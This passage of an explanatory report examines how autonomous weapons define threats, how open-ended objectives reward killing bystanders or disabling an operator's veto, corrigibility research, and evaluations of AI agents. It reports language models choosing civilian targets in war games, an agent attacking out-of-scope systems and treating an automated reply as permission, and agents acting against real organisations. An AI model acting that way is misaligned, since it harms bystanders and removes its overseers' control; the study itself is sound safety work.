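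Other patterns are hard to tell from ordinary life. State Department officials complained to the White House that the CIA seemed to regard any "three guys doing jumping jacks" as a terrorist training camp. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) repeated the remark in its criticism of the strikes. Men in a rural district may carry rifles, travel in convoy and gather in walled compounds without having anything to do with an insurgency. Precision also falls where militants are rare, as in the earlier example of fighters among civilians, so a pattern that worked in one valley could do badly in the next.

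### Everyone inside a zone

Location can be an excellent guide to what a target is, provided nobody else goes there. *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018), a book on autonomous weapons by a former US Army Ranger, gives the example of weapons that hunt submarines. A large metal object moving underwater isn't civilian, as a hospital or school would be, but it might be one of your own submarines, which is a serious problem.

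On land, people live in the places that armies want to clear. American commanders in Vietnam declared "free-fire zones", later renamed "specified strike zones", in areas that they presumed held no friendly troops or civilians. They often dropped leaflets or moved villagers out first, and then treated those who remained as the enemy. Many civilians stayed or came back because their homes and fields were there, and inside the zone they could not easily show that they were not the enemy.

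In December 2024, the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* reported soldiers' accounts of something similar near the Netzarim corridor, a strip of land across the middle of Gaza that Israeli forces then held. The soldiers described an area where troops shot anyone who entered. One officer said the army had announced more than 200 dead militants but had confirmed only ten as known Hamas operatives. This suggests that the main evidence that most of the dead were militants was where they had been, though some may have been fighters the army failed to identify. The Israeli military replied that its operations there followed approved procedures and orders.

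A warning doesn't change anyone's legal status, so civilians who ignore it, or never receive it, remain civilians. If somebody has made sure that a zone is empty of civilians and will stay empty, the zone keeps bystanders away from a weapon that would fail to recognise them, but it doesn't really define a threat.

### Anyone who could do harm

Few armies would openly adopt a rule that everyone capable of harm is a threat. When armies do apply the idea, they tend to use a proxy for the ability to fight, usually age and sex. Powell's unit used the phrase "military-age male", which, Zenko notes, military doctrine does not define. Cameron Munter, a former American ambassador to Pakistan, told an interviewer that the standard for who could be hit was "a male between the ages of 20 and 40", according to Common Dreams.

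A defender who waits for proof of intent may get it too late, and a suicide bomber can look like anyone else. A wide definition may also be acceptable when the response is mild. Zenko mentions that in unsecured parts of Afghanistan, soldiers or police could require any male between 15 and 70 to have a biometric scan. The scan takes some of an innocent man's time and perhaps some of his dignity, but a weapon using the same definition would kill him.

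The best-known American example is how officials counted the dead. In 2012 the *New York Times* reported that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. ProPublica's *Dissecting Obama's Standard on Drone Strike Deaths* says the newspaper found that this standard allowed the president's counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, to claim in June 2011 that nearly a year had passed without a collateral death. The standard troubled some people inside the CIA. The Intercept (2014) quotes one official from the *Times* report, who complained that his colleagues counted corpses without really being sure who they were. The White House later denied that it deemed all military-age males near a target to be combatants, in a fact sheet cited in Common Dreams' *6 Months After Obama Promised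 to Divulge More on Drones* (2013).

If the original report was right, the rule made mistakes very hard to detect. Almost every man killed in error would have been recorded as a combatant, so precision would have looked close to perfect however low it was.

Even a sensible air-defence model can contain a weak version of this definition. In Hammond's example, a capable target still counts as a threat with probability 0.1 when it isn't hostile. That makes sense for a foreign warship, whose captain may decide to attack. But if software assigned the same probability to each of a hundred harmless adults, their threat values would add up to 10, the same total as ten certain attackers. If shots cost little enough, software using the assignment formula would engage all of them.

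### How a definition comes to include everyone present

Two of these definitions include nearly everyone from the start. Almost every adult is able to do harm, and a zone covers everyone inside it, including anyone who ends up inside when a commander moves the boundary.

Definitions based on membership, conduct or patterns start narrower but can widen in use. A definition based on membership widens if contact with a member counts as evidence of membership. If a group has 100 members, each regularly in touch with 30 different people outside it, the list can grow from 100 to 3,100, and the contacts of those 3,100 then come under suspicion. A definition based on conduct widens when the weapon provokes the behaviour that counts as hostile, as the helicopter's warning burst did. One based on patterns widens when the attacker assumes that everyone killed was a militant, because each strike then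 seems to confirm the pattern that led to it.

It also matters how a person can stop counting as a threat. Someone who takes part in the fighting can stop, and someone in a zone can leave if they know where the boundary is and have somewhere to go, but a man of thirty cannot change his age. Conduct is the only one of the five criteria that routinely stops applying when people stop fighting, which is a good reason to prefer it even though hostile conduct is hard to recognise.

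People who can't remove themselves from the list of threats depend on somebody having evidence about them. Additional Protocol I, one of the main treaties of IHL, presumes in cases of doubt that a person is a civilian. A system that engages everyone it has not ruled out as a threat applies the opposite presumption. If there are 1,000 people in an area and good evidence about only 100 of them, the choice of presumption determines whether the system engages the other 900. That choice will probably matter more than any improvement to the scoring.

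### What a fixed profile cannot register

An autonomous weapon can apply any definition of a threat only through a target profile that people wrote beforehand. The ICRC argues that such weapons should therefore be used only against targets whose legal classification will probably stay the same between activation and strike. It doubts that human targets can ever meet this test, because people's movements and behaviour vary so much in war.

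The law has no single agreed sign for surrender, and states disagree even about the white flag. Belgium and France read it as surrender, while Canada and the United States read it as a wish to negotiate. Wounded soldiers are no easier to recognise. One may lie unconscious, another may gesture incoherently in pain, and a third may move towards the enemy line to surrender and get treatment. Roux and van Vuuren's rule about heading, which is meant for aircraft, would give that third soldier a higher threat value than he had while fighting from a trench.

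An army that released many such weapons at once would probably hit some people who were already out of the fight. The ICRC warns that this could, in some circumstances, violate the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors.

Carrying a rifle doesn't determine a person's status either. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base during a war. He keeps his protection from attack if he means to sell them for his own profit, but if he means to help the enemy, he is taking a direct part in hostilities and loses that protection for as long as he does so. The weapons and the escape could be identical in both cases. A shepherd carrying a rifle to guard his flock would look much the same.

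Objects can be just as hard to classify. Suppose an army requisitions a civilian vehicle to carry troops to the front for two hours a day. A profile that matched the vehicle perfectly would be right only during those two hours. The ICRC rejects classifying objects in advance when they are military only by use or purpose, because that would remove the duty to keep checking. Objects that are military by nature are much less of a problem. This difference underlies the ICRC's proposal for a treaty with stricter rules for weapons aimed at people than for weapons aimed at such objects.

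The ICRC may underrate what machines will be able to perceive. Its argument is legal and conceptual, not a test of particular software, and a camera with good image recognition could detect raised hands that a heat sensor would miss. Better recognition should reduce some errors. But a clear picture of the thief wouldn't show why he took the guns, and it wouldn't help a commander who has to judge, when activating the weapon, the status of people who have not yet come into view.

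### The girl who scouted for the Taliban

Even a machine that applied the legal categories perfectly might do something terrible. Scharre was in a Ranger sniper team on a mountaintop near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan when a girl of about five or six walked a slow circle around the team with a couple of goats. The soldiers heard a radio chirp and realised that she was reporting their position. Taliban fighters arrived soon afterwards, and there was a gunfight. Burt (2018), who reviewed the book, dates the incident to 2004.

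When the soldiers later discussed what they should do if it happened again, they talked about stopping the civilian and searching for a radio. Nobody suggested shooting the girl. Scharre believes that shooting her would have been wrong but legal, because she was scouting for the enemy and the law sets no minimum age for taking part in hostilities. He concludes that a machine programmed to comply with the laws of war would have killed her.

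The legal half of this is mostly right but disputable. Passing on a unit's position for an attack is a standard example of direct participation in hostilities. However, three or four soldiers can catch a small child, and the ICRC's 2009 guidance says that attackers should use no more force than they need. Some governments and lawyers reject that part of the guidance.

Scharre's conclusion that the machine would have killed the girl holds only if the designers had also programmed it to engage everyone the law allowed it to engage. The law permits attacks on people who take part in hostilities but doesn't require them, so a machine that obeyed the law perfectly could have let her walk away. The soldiers had the same permission and never considered using it. A machine that engages targets from a ranked list treats the permission as an instruction unless it is given some other reason to hold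 back.

A sensible rule against engaging young children would have protected this girl, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand. They would also have had to think of frightened teenagers, farmers coerced at gunpoint, and everyone else a decent soldier would spare without needing a rule.

### Could a machine be more consistent than a frightened soldier?

Soldiers don't always behave as well as Scharre's team did. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes the best-known case for machines in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He points to a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that all non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, and about one in ten admitted mistreating non-combatants. Arkin argues that a robot feels no anger or fear and has no need to protect itself, so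 it could hold its fire where a soldier would shoot first. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any lethal action that broke a programmed constraint.

Arkin also argues that robots could avoid the human habit of forcing new information into an existing picture. Evidence from air defence supports him. When participants in Liebhaber and Feher's study met data that didn't fit their idea of what an aircraft was, they explained the mismatch away in about 36% of cases, and the researchers found no sign that anyone switched to a different idea. Scharre notes that some people expect machines to improve on humans in war, as self-driving cars may on the roads.

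This is a serious argument, and pointing out that machines make mistakes doesn't answer it, because soldiers make terrible ones. But consistency is only valuable if the definition is right. Suppose one soldier in ten would mistake a farmer's irrigation pipe for a rocket launcher. In 100 such encounters, 100 different soldiers would shoot about ten farmers, while 100 identical machines might shoot all 100 if their software had the same flaw, and would shoot none if it didn't. Machines also have an advantage once the army notices a mistake, because a single correction could fix every copy, while the army has to retrain its soldiers one by one.

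The comparison with cars fails here. Car crashes are obvious, and the police and insurers record them, but a man whom a weapon kills in error may be recorded as a militant, as the reported American counting rule would have ensured. A fair comparison of machines with soldiers would have to establish who the dead were. It would also have to include the people whom soldiers chose not to shoot, and armies have little reason to keep records of them.

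The machine's lack of fear helps bystanders only if its designers make it wait longer before firing. A robot that patrols alone can wait, because waiting too long risks only the robot. But a gun that defends a base protects people who have as much reason to be afraid as any soldier at a checkpoint, and they or their commanders decide how long it waits.

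## Objectives that reward the removal of threats

Even if engineers solved the problem of definition, and a weapon could distinguish a fighter from a farmer every time, it might still kill the farmer unless its objective included a reason to leave farmers alone.

*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025), a white paper that responds to the United Nations negotiations, describes a drone that finds its target in a crowded marketplace and attacks without taking the civilians into account. The drone identifies its target correctly, but the people around him die because its objective doesn't count them. This scenario, like the others in the white paper, is invented, so it shows how such deaths could happen but isn't evidence that any weapon has behaved this way.

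### Three instructions

A commander could tell a weapon to destroy specific targets, to protect a particular asset or to minimise threat. Against six incoming missiles, all three instructions might produce the same shots, but they differ in when the job is finished.

"Destroy these targets" has a natural end, because a weapon with six missiles on its list is done once it has destroyed six. (Software that tried to maximise the probability of destruction might never be quite certain, and could go on firing at wreckage. But it would have no reason to add a seventh target.)

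The instruction "protect this asset" has no point of completion, since something could always destroy the asset later. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that some tasks have no final state that marks completion, and the agent keeps earning reward. One advantage of the instruction is that the weapon gains nothing by chasing a boat that has turned round and left.

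The objective "minimise threat" has no natural end, for the same reason that the standard assignment formula has none. Each new arrival raises the total threat again. The objective also doesn't specify anything worth protecting.

The total is also only a measurement, and it can fall without anyone becoming safer. In another of Colijn and Podar's scenarios, a system has to reduce the enemy's presence, and its designers measure progress by how much gunfire it detects. The system starts attacking construction sites and fireworks. A competent engineer would probably catch this mistake but might miss a subtler one.

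### Forty bystanders

Protecting an asset sounds like the most benign open-ended instruction, so it makes a fair test. Let $h_j$ be the chance that person $j$ destroys the asset. If these chances are independent, the asset survives with probability

$$S = \prod_j (1-h_j)$$

Forty bystanders are nearby. The software correctly classifies all of them as civilians, but it assigns each one an $h$ of 0.001 because any of them might do something dangerous. The asset then survives with probability $0.999^{40}$, or about 0.961. Removing all forty raises this probability to 1.

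The designers accounted for civilians by deducting 0.5 points from the score for each civilian death. Losing the asset deducts 1,000 points. Leaving all forty civilians alone carries about a 3.9% chance of losing the asset, which is an expected loss of about 39 points, while killing them all deducts 20. Killing them therefore gives the better score, even though the software has made no classification errors.

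A larger penalty per death would save the forty people, but only above a threshold. At 0.97 points per death the best plan kills all forty, and at 0.99 it kills nobody. No penalty makes it best to kill only some of them, because each removal makes the asset more likely to survive everything else, which makes the next removal worth slightly more. By contrast, in the earlier assignment example, each extra shot at a target was worth less than the one before.

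Suppose the designers set a cautious penalty of 10 points per death. As a rough rule, killing a person raises the score when $h$ exceeds the penalty divided by the value of the asset, which here is 10/1,000, or 1%. The forty are now safe while they stand still. If one of them runs towards the gate and the software increases his $h$ to 2%, killing him raises the score. If a commander decides that the asset is worth 100,000 points, the threshold drops to 0.01% and killing all forty would once again raise the score.

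The result also depends on what else the system can do. If it could remove the danger by closing a gate for one point, it would do so, but a system that has only a gun has fewer options.

### A price and a prohibition

A prohibition removes an option before the software compares scores. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026), a failure-mode analysis, formally distinguishes costs, which count towards a plan's value, from hard constraints, which determine which plans are feasible. If the weapon may not engage anyone it classifies as a civilian, the best remaining plan leaves the forty alone, with a survival chance of 0.961. It would still be the best plan if the asset were a thousand times more valuable.

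In a fixed situation, a large enough penalty has the same effect as a prohibition, and Lindner and colleagues explain that a designer can use one in place of a constraint. But how large the penalty must be depends on the situation, as the examples of the running man and the revalued asset show, and nobody can calculate it for every situation in advance.

A prohibition covers only what its drafters thought to forbid, and a ban on engaging civilians protects only those the software recognises as civilians. No classifier is certain, so a ban on any chance of killing a civilian would rule out firing anywhere near people. Somebody therefore has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. If they accept more doubt when the asset is valuable, they are again trading risk to civilians against the value of the asset.

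### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a story about such an objective at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"* reproduces the society's account. In the story, a simulated AI-enabled drone earned points for finding and destroying surface-to-air missile sites, but a human operator gave the final go or no-go. Sometimes the operator refused permission, which lost the drone points, so it killed the operator. The trainers then taught it that it would lose points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders instead.

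None of this happened. Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never run such a test and wouldn't need to run one to see that the outcome was plausible. Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, also denied that any such simulation had taken place. Vice (2023) updated its report three times in about eleven hours as the corrections came in. The story is therefore not evidence of how any real drone behaves, and is useful only as an argument.

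Suppose a drone earns one point for each of ten sites it destroys, and the operator would veto three of the strikes. The drone scores 7 if it obeys him and 10 if it has no operator. If the penalty for killing him is 2 points, the drone scores 8 by doing so, which is still more than it would score by obeying. If the penalty is 5 points, killing him lowers its score to 5, but it can destroy the communication tower without penalty and score 10. The larger penalty removes the drone's incentive to kill the operator, but the drone still scores more when his vetoes can't reach it.

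The War Zone asked why the designers of such a system would deduct points for attacking friendly forces when they could block such attacks altogether. It also asked how a drone that needed human permission for lethal strikes could have killed its operator. The story makes sense only if the drone could treat silence as permission. If it physically couldn't fire without a "yes", killing the operator would reduce its score to zero, so it would score higher by keeping him alive and his radio working. The danger is therefore much greater with a person "on the loop", who can veto a strike, than with a person "in the loop", who has to approve it. Even then, a drone that needed approval would score better if it misled the operator into giving it.

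### Rewarding obedience

One fix is to reward the drone for accepting a veto. If each vetoed site earned the same point as a destroyed one, the drone would score 10 either way and gain nothing by preventing vetoes. This works only if the two rewards are equal. If a veto earned half a point, the drone would still score higher without the operator, and if it earned two points, the drone would score higher by provoking vetoes, perhaps by proposing to bomb a hospital.

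*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proves a general version of this for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent can gain by preventing people from pressing the button if the reward for shutting down is too low, or by getting them to press it, possibly by deliberately causing harm, if the reward is too high. The paper calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. Such a system tolerates the button, doesn't deceive its programmers, and repairs a broken safety measure or at least reports it. The drone with perfectly balanced rewards would have no reason to fix a broken radio.

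Soares and colleagues are also sceptical of adding penalties for deception and for blocking the button. A system with such penalties still has an incentive to search for interference that the penalties don't cover, as in the communication tower example. They consider this search a design failure even if it never succeeds. In 2015 they knew of no objective that met all their conditions.

### A weapon that is unsure what people want

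*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can act without asking the human, propose the action and wait for an answer, or switch itself off. If the human always decides correctly, they will allow the action only if it is good, so waiting is never worse than acting. Waiting is strictly better if the action could be either good or bad, because the human's answer gives the robot information it lacks.

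In a hypothetical example, a strike is worth 10 points to the operator if it is right and -20 points if it is wrong. The operator knows whether the strike is right but sometimes gives the wrong answer, and does so equally often for right and wrong strikes.

| Robot's confidence that the strike is right | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect operator | Operator error rate above which acting is better |
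|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 46% |
| 90% | 7.0 | 9.0 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0% |

A robot that is 70% confident does better to wait even for an operator who is wrong almost half the time, but at 99% confidence, an operator who is wrong one time in thirty is no longer worth waiting for. A robot that is certain has a reason to bypass anyone who ever makes a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that if the human is fallible, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

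Making the machine uncertain about its objective is the most appealing remedy, because obeying people then helps it meet that objective. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance, in which a robot that is too uncertain asks so often that it becomes too inefficient to help. A gun that has only seconds to stop a missile doesn't have time to ask an operator before every shot.

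A system's uncertainty about its objective also helps only if the possibilities it considers include the right one. Soares and colleagues describe a system whose goal is to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and willingly learn the answer, yet still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. Similarly, a weapon might be unsure which of two formulas measures threat correctly but certain that it should minimise one of them.

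The game also doesn't address the risk to bystanders. The robot defers to the operator because its objective is to serve him. If he is indifferent to the forty people near the asset, even a perfectly deferential weapon will protect them no more than he would.

### Optimising less

Other remedies keep the objective but limit how hard the system pursues it. A satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough. If the asset needs only a 95% chance of survival, the system can leave all forty bystanders alone, because their presence reduces the chance only to 96.1%. But killing all forty also meets the threshold, and satisficing gives the system no reason to prefer one plan over the other. A second rule that favours the least force would fix this, but the bystanders' protection would then come mostly from that rule. Even then, if a commander required a 99% chance, the system could leave only ten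 of the forty alone.

A quantiliser chooses at random from the higher-scoring actions people have taken. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper whose abstract, in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that must win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) explains that a 0.1-quantiliser ranks human demonstrations by the stated score and picks at random from the top tenth, so it can't choose any action more than ten times as often as the people did.

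If one in 10,000 recorded decisions by gun crews were a massacre, the quantiliser would choose a massacre at most once in 1,000 decisions. Choosing the best-scoring plan gives no such guarantee. But a weapon that made 1,000 decisions could still commit one massacre on average. The method also needs a trustworthy set of demonstrations, which would rule out records from the helicopter crews in Vietnam who fired at anyone who moved. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where a trustworthy set would come from.

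Carey shows that the guarantee is useful when the score overstates how well the system is doing, but can fail when the error is not limited in this way. In his tests on three simulated games, quantilisers did better at the real task than programs that maximised a flawed score. A quantiliser clearly beat plain imitation of the human players in only one game, and quantilisers did somewhat worse in the other two.

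*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) questions whether this kind of caution is worthwhile, because it weakens a system's planning in general. Weaker planning would presumably be unacceptable to the crew of a ship under missile attack. The paper presents short planning horizons as more promising, since they remove the incentive for schemes that bring benefits only later. A drone that scored only the next few seconds would gain little from killing an operator to prevent vetoes an hour later.

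A short horizon would also help the forty bystanders. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the asset over an hour, the chance over the next minute is about one in 60,000. Removing that chance is worth less than 0.02 points, far below even the original penalty of 0.5. But if an attacker needed twenty minutes to get into position, a weapon with such a short horizon would also ignore him until he was nearly there.

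### Penalising side effects

An impact penalty discourages a system from changing the world more than it needs to. Lindner and colleagues write the general form, slightly simplified here, as

$$R = R_{\text{spec}} - \lambda d$$

$R_{\text{spec}}$ is the score the designers specified, and $d$ measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, usually what would have happened if the system had done nothing. $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is attractive because designers don't have to list every possible harm.

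Using inaction as the baseline for measuring impact is a serious problem for a defensive weapon. Lindner and colleagues point out that doing nothing isn't always safe, as when a car is already moving down a highway. If a ship's gun does nothing, the missile hits. Saving the ship and its crew then counts as a large impact, so the penalty discourages it. Some versions of the penalty reward undoing the good result. In one example, a robot earns its reward by taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls, then puts the vase back to reduce its impact.

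The penalty also has to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Lindner and colleagues describe a hypothetical chemical plant that is penalized for the mass of its waste and so produces a little poison rather than a lot of oxygen. If a weapon's penalty were based on physical damage, demolishing an empty barn might count as worse than killing a person. To correct this, designers would have to specify how much each kind of harm matters, which the penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

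Setting $\lambda$ is also difficult. A common method starts with a high penalty and lowers it until the system does something useful, but one step can take the system from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. This can happen in the bystander example if a designer lowers the penalty for a death in steps of 0.5. The weapon spares everyone at 1.5 and at 1, but kills all forty at 0.5.

### Weapons that match and weapons that plan

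A weapons engineer could object that none of this describes real weapons. A Phalanx compares radar tracks with a profile and fires at those that match. It has no model of its crew and can't plan to stop them from switching it off. Soares and colleagues agree that simple agents are easy to shut down, and that the problem begins only when a system can consider options such as disabling its shutdown button.

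Even for systems that plan, Sienicki and Sienicki warn against inferring behaviour from incentives too quickly. An objective may favour continued operation, but a system will resist shutdown only if it acts on that incentive and has some means of interfering. A system that learned from rewards doesn't necessarily try to maximise them once in use. Colijn and Podar describe an invented scenario in which a unit ignores a recall order because its objective is to "defend at all costs", and in their summary of risks they state without qualification that AI resists shutdown. The scenario can't support such a general claim, and experiments are needed to establish whether AI agents resist in practice.

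The objection is convincing against the example of Hamilton's drone, at least for weapons like the Phalanx. It is weaker against the example of the forty bystanders, because that calculation is simple enough for a spreadsheet and requires no scheming or model of the operator. The danger would come from people who gave an open-ended objective to software with authority to fire, and who counted civilian deaths as a penalty when they needed to prohibit them.

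### When a wrong objective is dangerous

Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that a gap between the stated objective and the intended one is not dangerous by itself. Every score is a simplification, and the best plan can still be the same, as when the stated score is always exactly twice the intended one. The gap matters when at least one of the plans with the highest stated score is unacceptable, and even then another safeguard may prevent the system from carrying it out.

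If the stated score and the intended score never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on any feasible plan, the plan with the best stated score is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse on the intended score than the best feasible plan. So a stated score that is only slightly wrong on every feasible plan does limited damage, provided the intended score leaves out nothing vital.

But the condition has to hold for every feasible plan, including those nobody has tried. Suppose the designers of the bystander system intended a civilian death to subtract 1,000 points, the same as losing the asset. For the plan that leaves everyone alone, the stated and intended scores are identical, at about −39. For the plan that kills all forty, the stated score is −20 and the intended score is −40,000. The designers would find no difference between the two scores in trials where the weapon never fired at a bystander, however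 many they ran.

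## Experiments with AI agents and with human approvers

The most direct way to test whether an AI agent would spare bystanders is to give it a ranked list of simulated people, with the bystanders near the bottom, and record where it stops. Armed forces may have run such tests without publishing them. The experiments below are less direct. Some let language models choose targets, and some check whether AI agents keep to the targets people give them. Others test whether people who must approve a machine's advice catch its mistakes.

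### Language models choosing targets

Armed forces have started to use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to help plan operations. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises to see which targets such models would pick. In each crisis, a single model played six anonymous countries over 14 turns. Each country could take up to three actions per turn from a menu of 30. Fifteen were non-strike actions such as diplomacy and cyber operations. The other 15 were strikes, with five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces. Drinkall knew of no earlier simulation of this kind that assessed targeting for legal and moral risk.

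All three models attacked civilian targets in some of their 30 runs. The fourth column shows Drinkall's averages divided by the share of runs with at least one such attack.

| Model | Runs with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Civilian strikes per run that had any | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 67% | 3.47 | about 5 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 | 4 or 5 | 16.8 |
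| Gemini-2.5 | 17% | 0.90 | about 5 | 14.8 |

The models chose civilian targets much less often than they would have at random. A run contained 252 actions if every country used all of its turns, and random choices would have produced 42 civilian strikes. LLaMA-3.1, the worst of the three models, averaged between three and four per run. This is some evidence of restraint, but the law prohibits even one deliberate attack on a civilian target.

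Gemini-2.5 attacked civilians in only five runs, against 20 for LLaMA-3.1, but both models averaged about five such attacks per affected run. Retaliation might explain why the number of attacks was similar once they began, since each country read a summary of what the others had done. The first strike might also have made later ones seem normal. Averages can't distinguish between these explanations, and with only five affected runs for Gemini-2.5, the similarity could be a coincidence.

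The attacks also became more harmful as the runs went on. Drinkall gave each kind of civilian or dual-use target a fixed casualty estimate, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average estimate per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, because the models shifted towards kinds of target with higher estimates. The estimates are rough, because each is an average of three historical attacks, and Drinkall intends them only for comparing models.

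Drinkall concedes that a menu with so many strikes on it may have encouraged aggression. The experiment also had no human players for comparison, and newer models have since replaced all three it tested. More importantly for a weapon that works down a list, the menu stayed the same on every turn, nothing was ranked by threat, and no list ran out. The experiment shows that some models will choose bystanders as targets when they have the option, but not whether a model would carry on until nobody was left.

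Drinkall describes a different kind of test, in which Mavi and colleagues (2025) gave models unlawful targeting instructions and measured how often they refused. A model could do well on this test and still choose a refugee camp from a list of targets without being told to.

### War games that measure escalation

Drinkall adapted his design from Rivera and colleagues' *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). They put language models in charge of eight simulated countries and scored how far each model escalated over time. All five models escalated to some degree.

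Later studies have focused on nuclear weapons. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested frontier models in simulated nuclear crises and described their reasoning as sophisticated. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers a wider set of decisions, including those about escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

These studies measure how far a conflict escalates, not who gets attacked. A country could escalate enormously while attacking only warships and missile sites, or it could keep a border skirmish small while shelling a refugee camp every day. A high escalation score is worrying for other reasons, but it is almost no evidence of whether a model can tell a combatant from a bystander or would stop attacking once the combatants were gone.

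Escalation scores are also hard to interpret without human players. Drinkall cites Emery's (2021) hypothesis that abstract, computer-assisted war games tend to produce more escalation, including nuclear use, because players don't see the human consequences. If Emery is right, people choosing from the same text menu might escalate too.

### Agents that leave their assigned targets

Cybersecurity tests provide better evidence on whether an agent keeps to its targets, because the testers specify what it may attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release and published the results in September 2026. The tests looked for supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on.

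GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack on targets outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. The attacks took place in a simulation, so no real system was at risk, and AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

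Unclear instructions may explain some of the attacks, but they can't explain all of them. AISI later reworded them to confine the agent explicitly to a list of local systems, and Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation. Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs that its surroundings were artificial. This could bias the figure in either direction, because a model that concludes nothing is real has less reason to hold back, while one that suspects its conduct is being tested might behave unusually well.

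The rise from one model to the next may also reflect greater skill rather than greater willingness to ignore limits, because the 29.2% counts only completed attacks, which take skill. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) covers a later AISI test of skill alone, in which Astra took over a well-defended simulated network in every completed run and Sol failed every time. If Sol had attempted as many out-of-scope attacks as Astra, it would probably have completed fewer. But AISI also found a higher rate of unsanctioned activity in general from Astra, so skill may not fully explain the rise.

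OpenAI's own evaluations were more favourable, finding Astra less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings could be right, since the newer model could do worse in one situation and still do better on average. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limitations and added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

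How Astra handled permission is at least as relevant to weapons as the percentages. It often asked before attacking and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security reports that Astra sometimes took this as approval, including when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Colonel Hamilton's imaginary drone was dangerous only if it could treat silence as permission, and Astra sometimes did something similar with a reply that neither gave nor refused permission.

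### Real systems outside the test

Some agents have gone outside their assigned targets on the live internet. In an earlier exercise, AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks, in 122 runs altogether. It later found that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. (The 122 runs are the whole exercise, not the number that went wrong.)

According to OpenAI's account of the exercise, the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems they could not. AISI had also given the agents internet access to download tools, but had not explained how they could and could not use it. AISI considers this a potential cause of the unsanctioned actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took two such actions while trying to get into the simulated network and retrieve the data it was supposed to find there.

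Sol therefore went outside its assigned targets in order to reach them. This supports the worry that an agent might treat outsiders as a means to its goal, like the drone that destroyed the communication tower. It isn't evidence that an agent would look for more targets after finishing its list, and checking for that would need a different test.

Claude, a family of models made by Anthropic, was involved in four incidents of another kind. According to Anthropic, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. An agent in that position can attack a real organisation while following its instructions. A weapon would have the same problem if its commander mistakenly told it that a zone contained no civilians.

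The main lesson for weapons is that a limit written into an agent's instructions is weaker than a limit on what the agent can do. Astra's instructions put some targets out of scope, but it could still attack them. A weapon that received its permitted zone as text would have the same weakness. A separate mechanism that disabled the trigger outside the zone would not depend on the agent's compliance.

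The percentages come from particular simulated environments with safeguards off, so they don't apply to weapons in the field, and nobody should expect an armed drone to attack bystanders in 29.2% of its missions. A gun like the Phalanx can't search for new ways to reach its goal, as these agents did. Attacking software also requires no ammunition, and none of these tests asked an agent to score people as threats.

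### Would a human approver catch the mistakes?

Human approval of each target, which defenders of targeting software often cite, helps only if the person really checks each one. AISI's automated reply did not do this.

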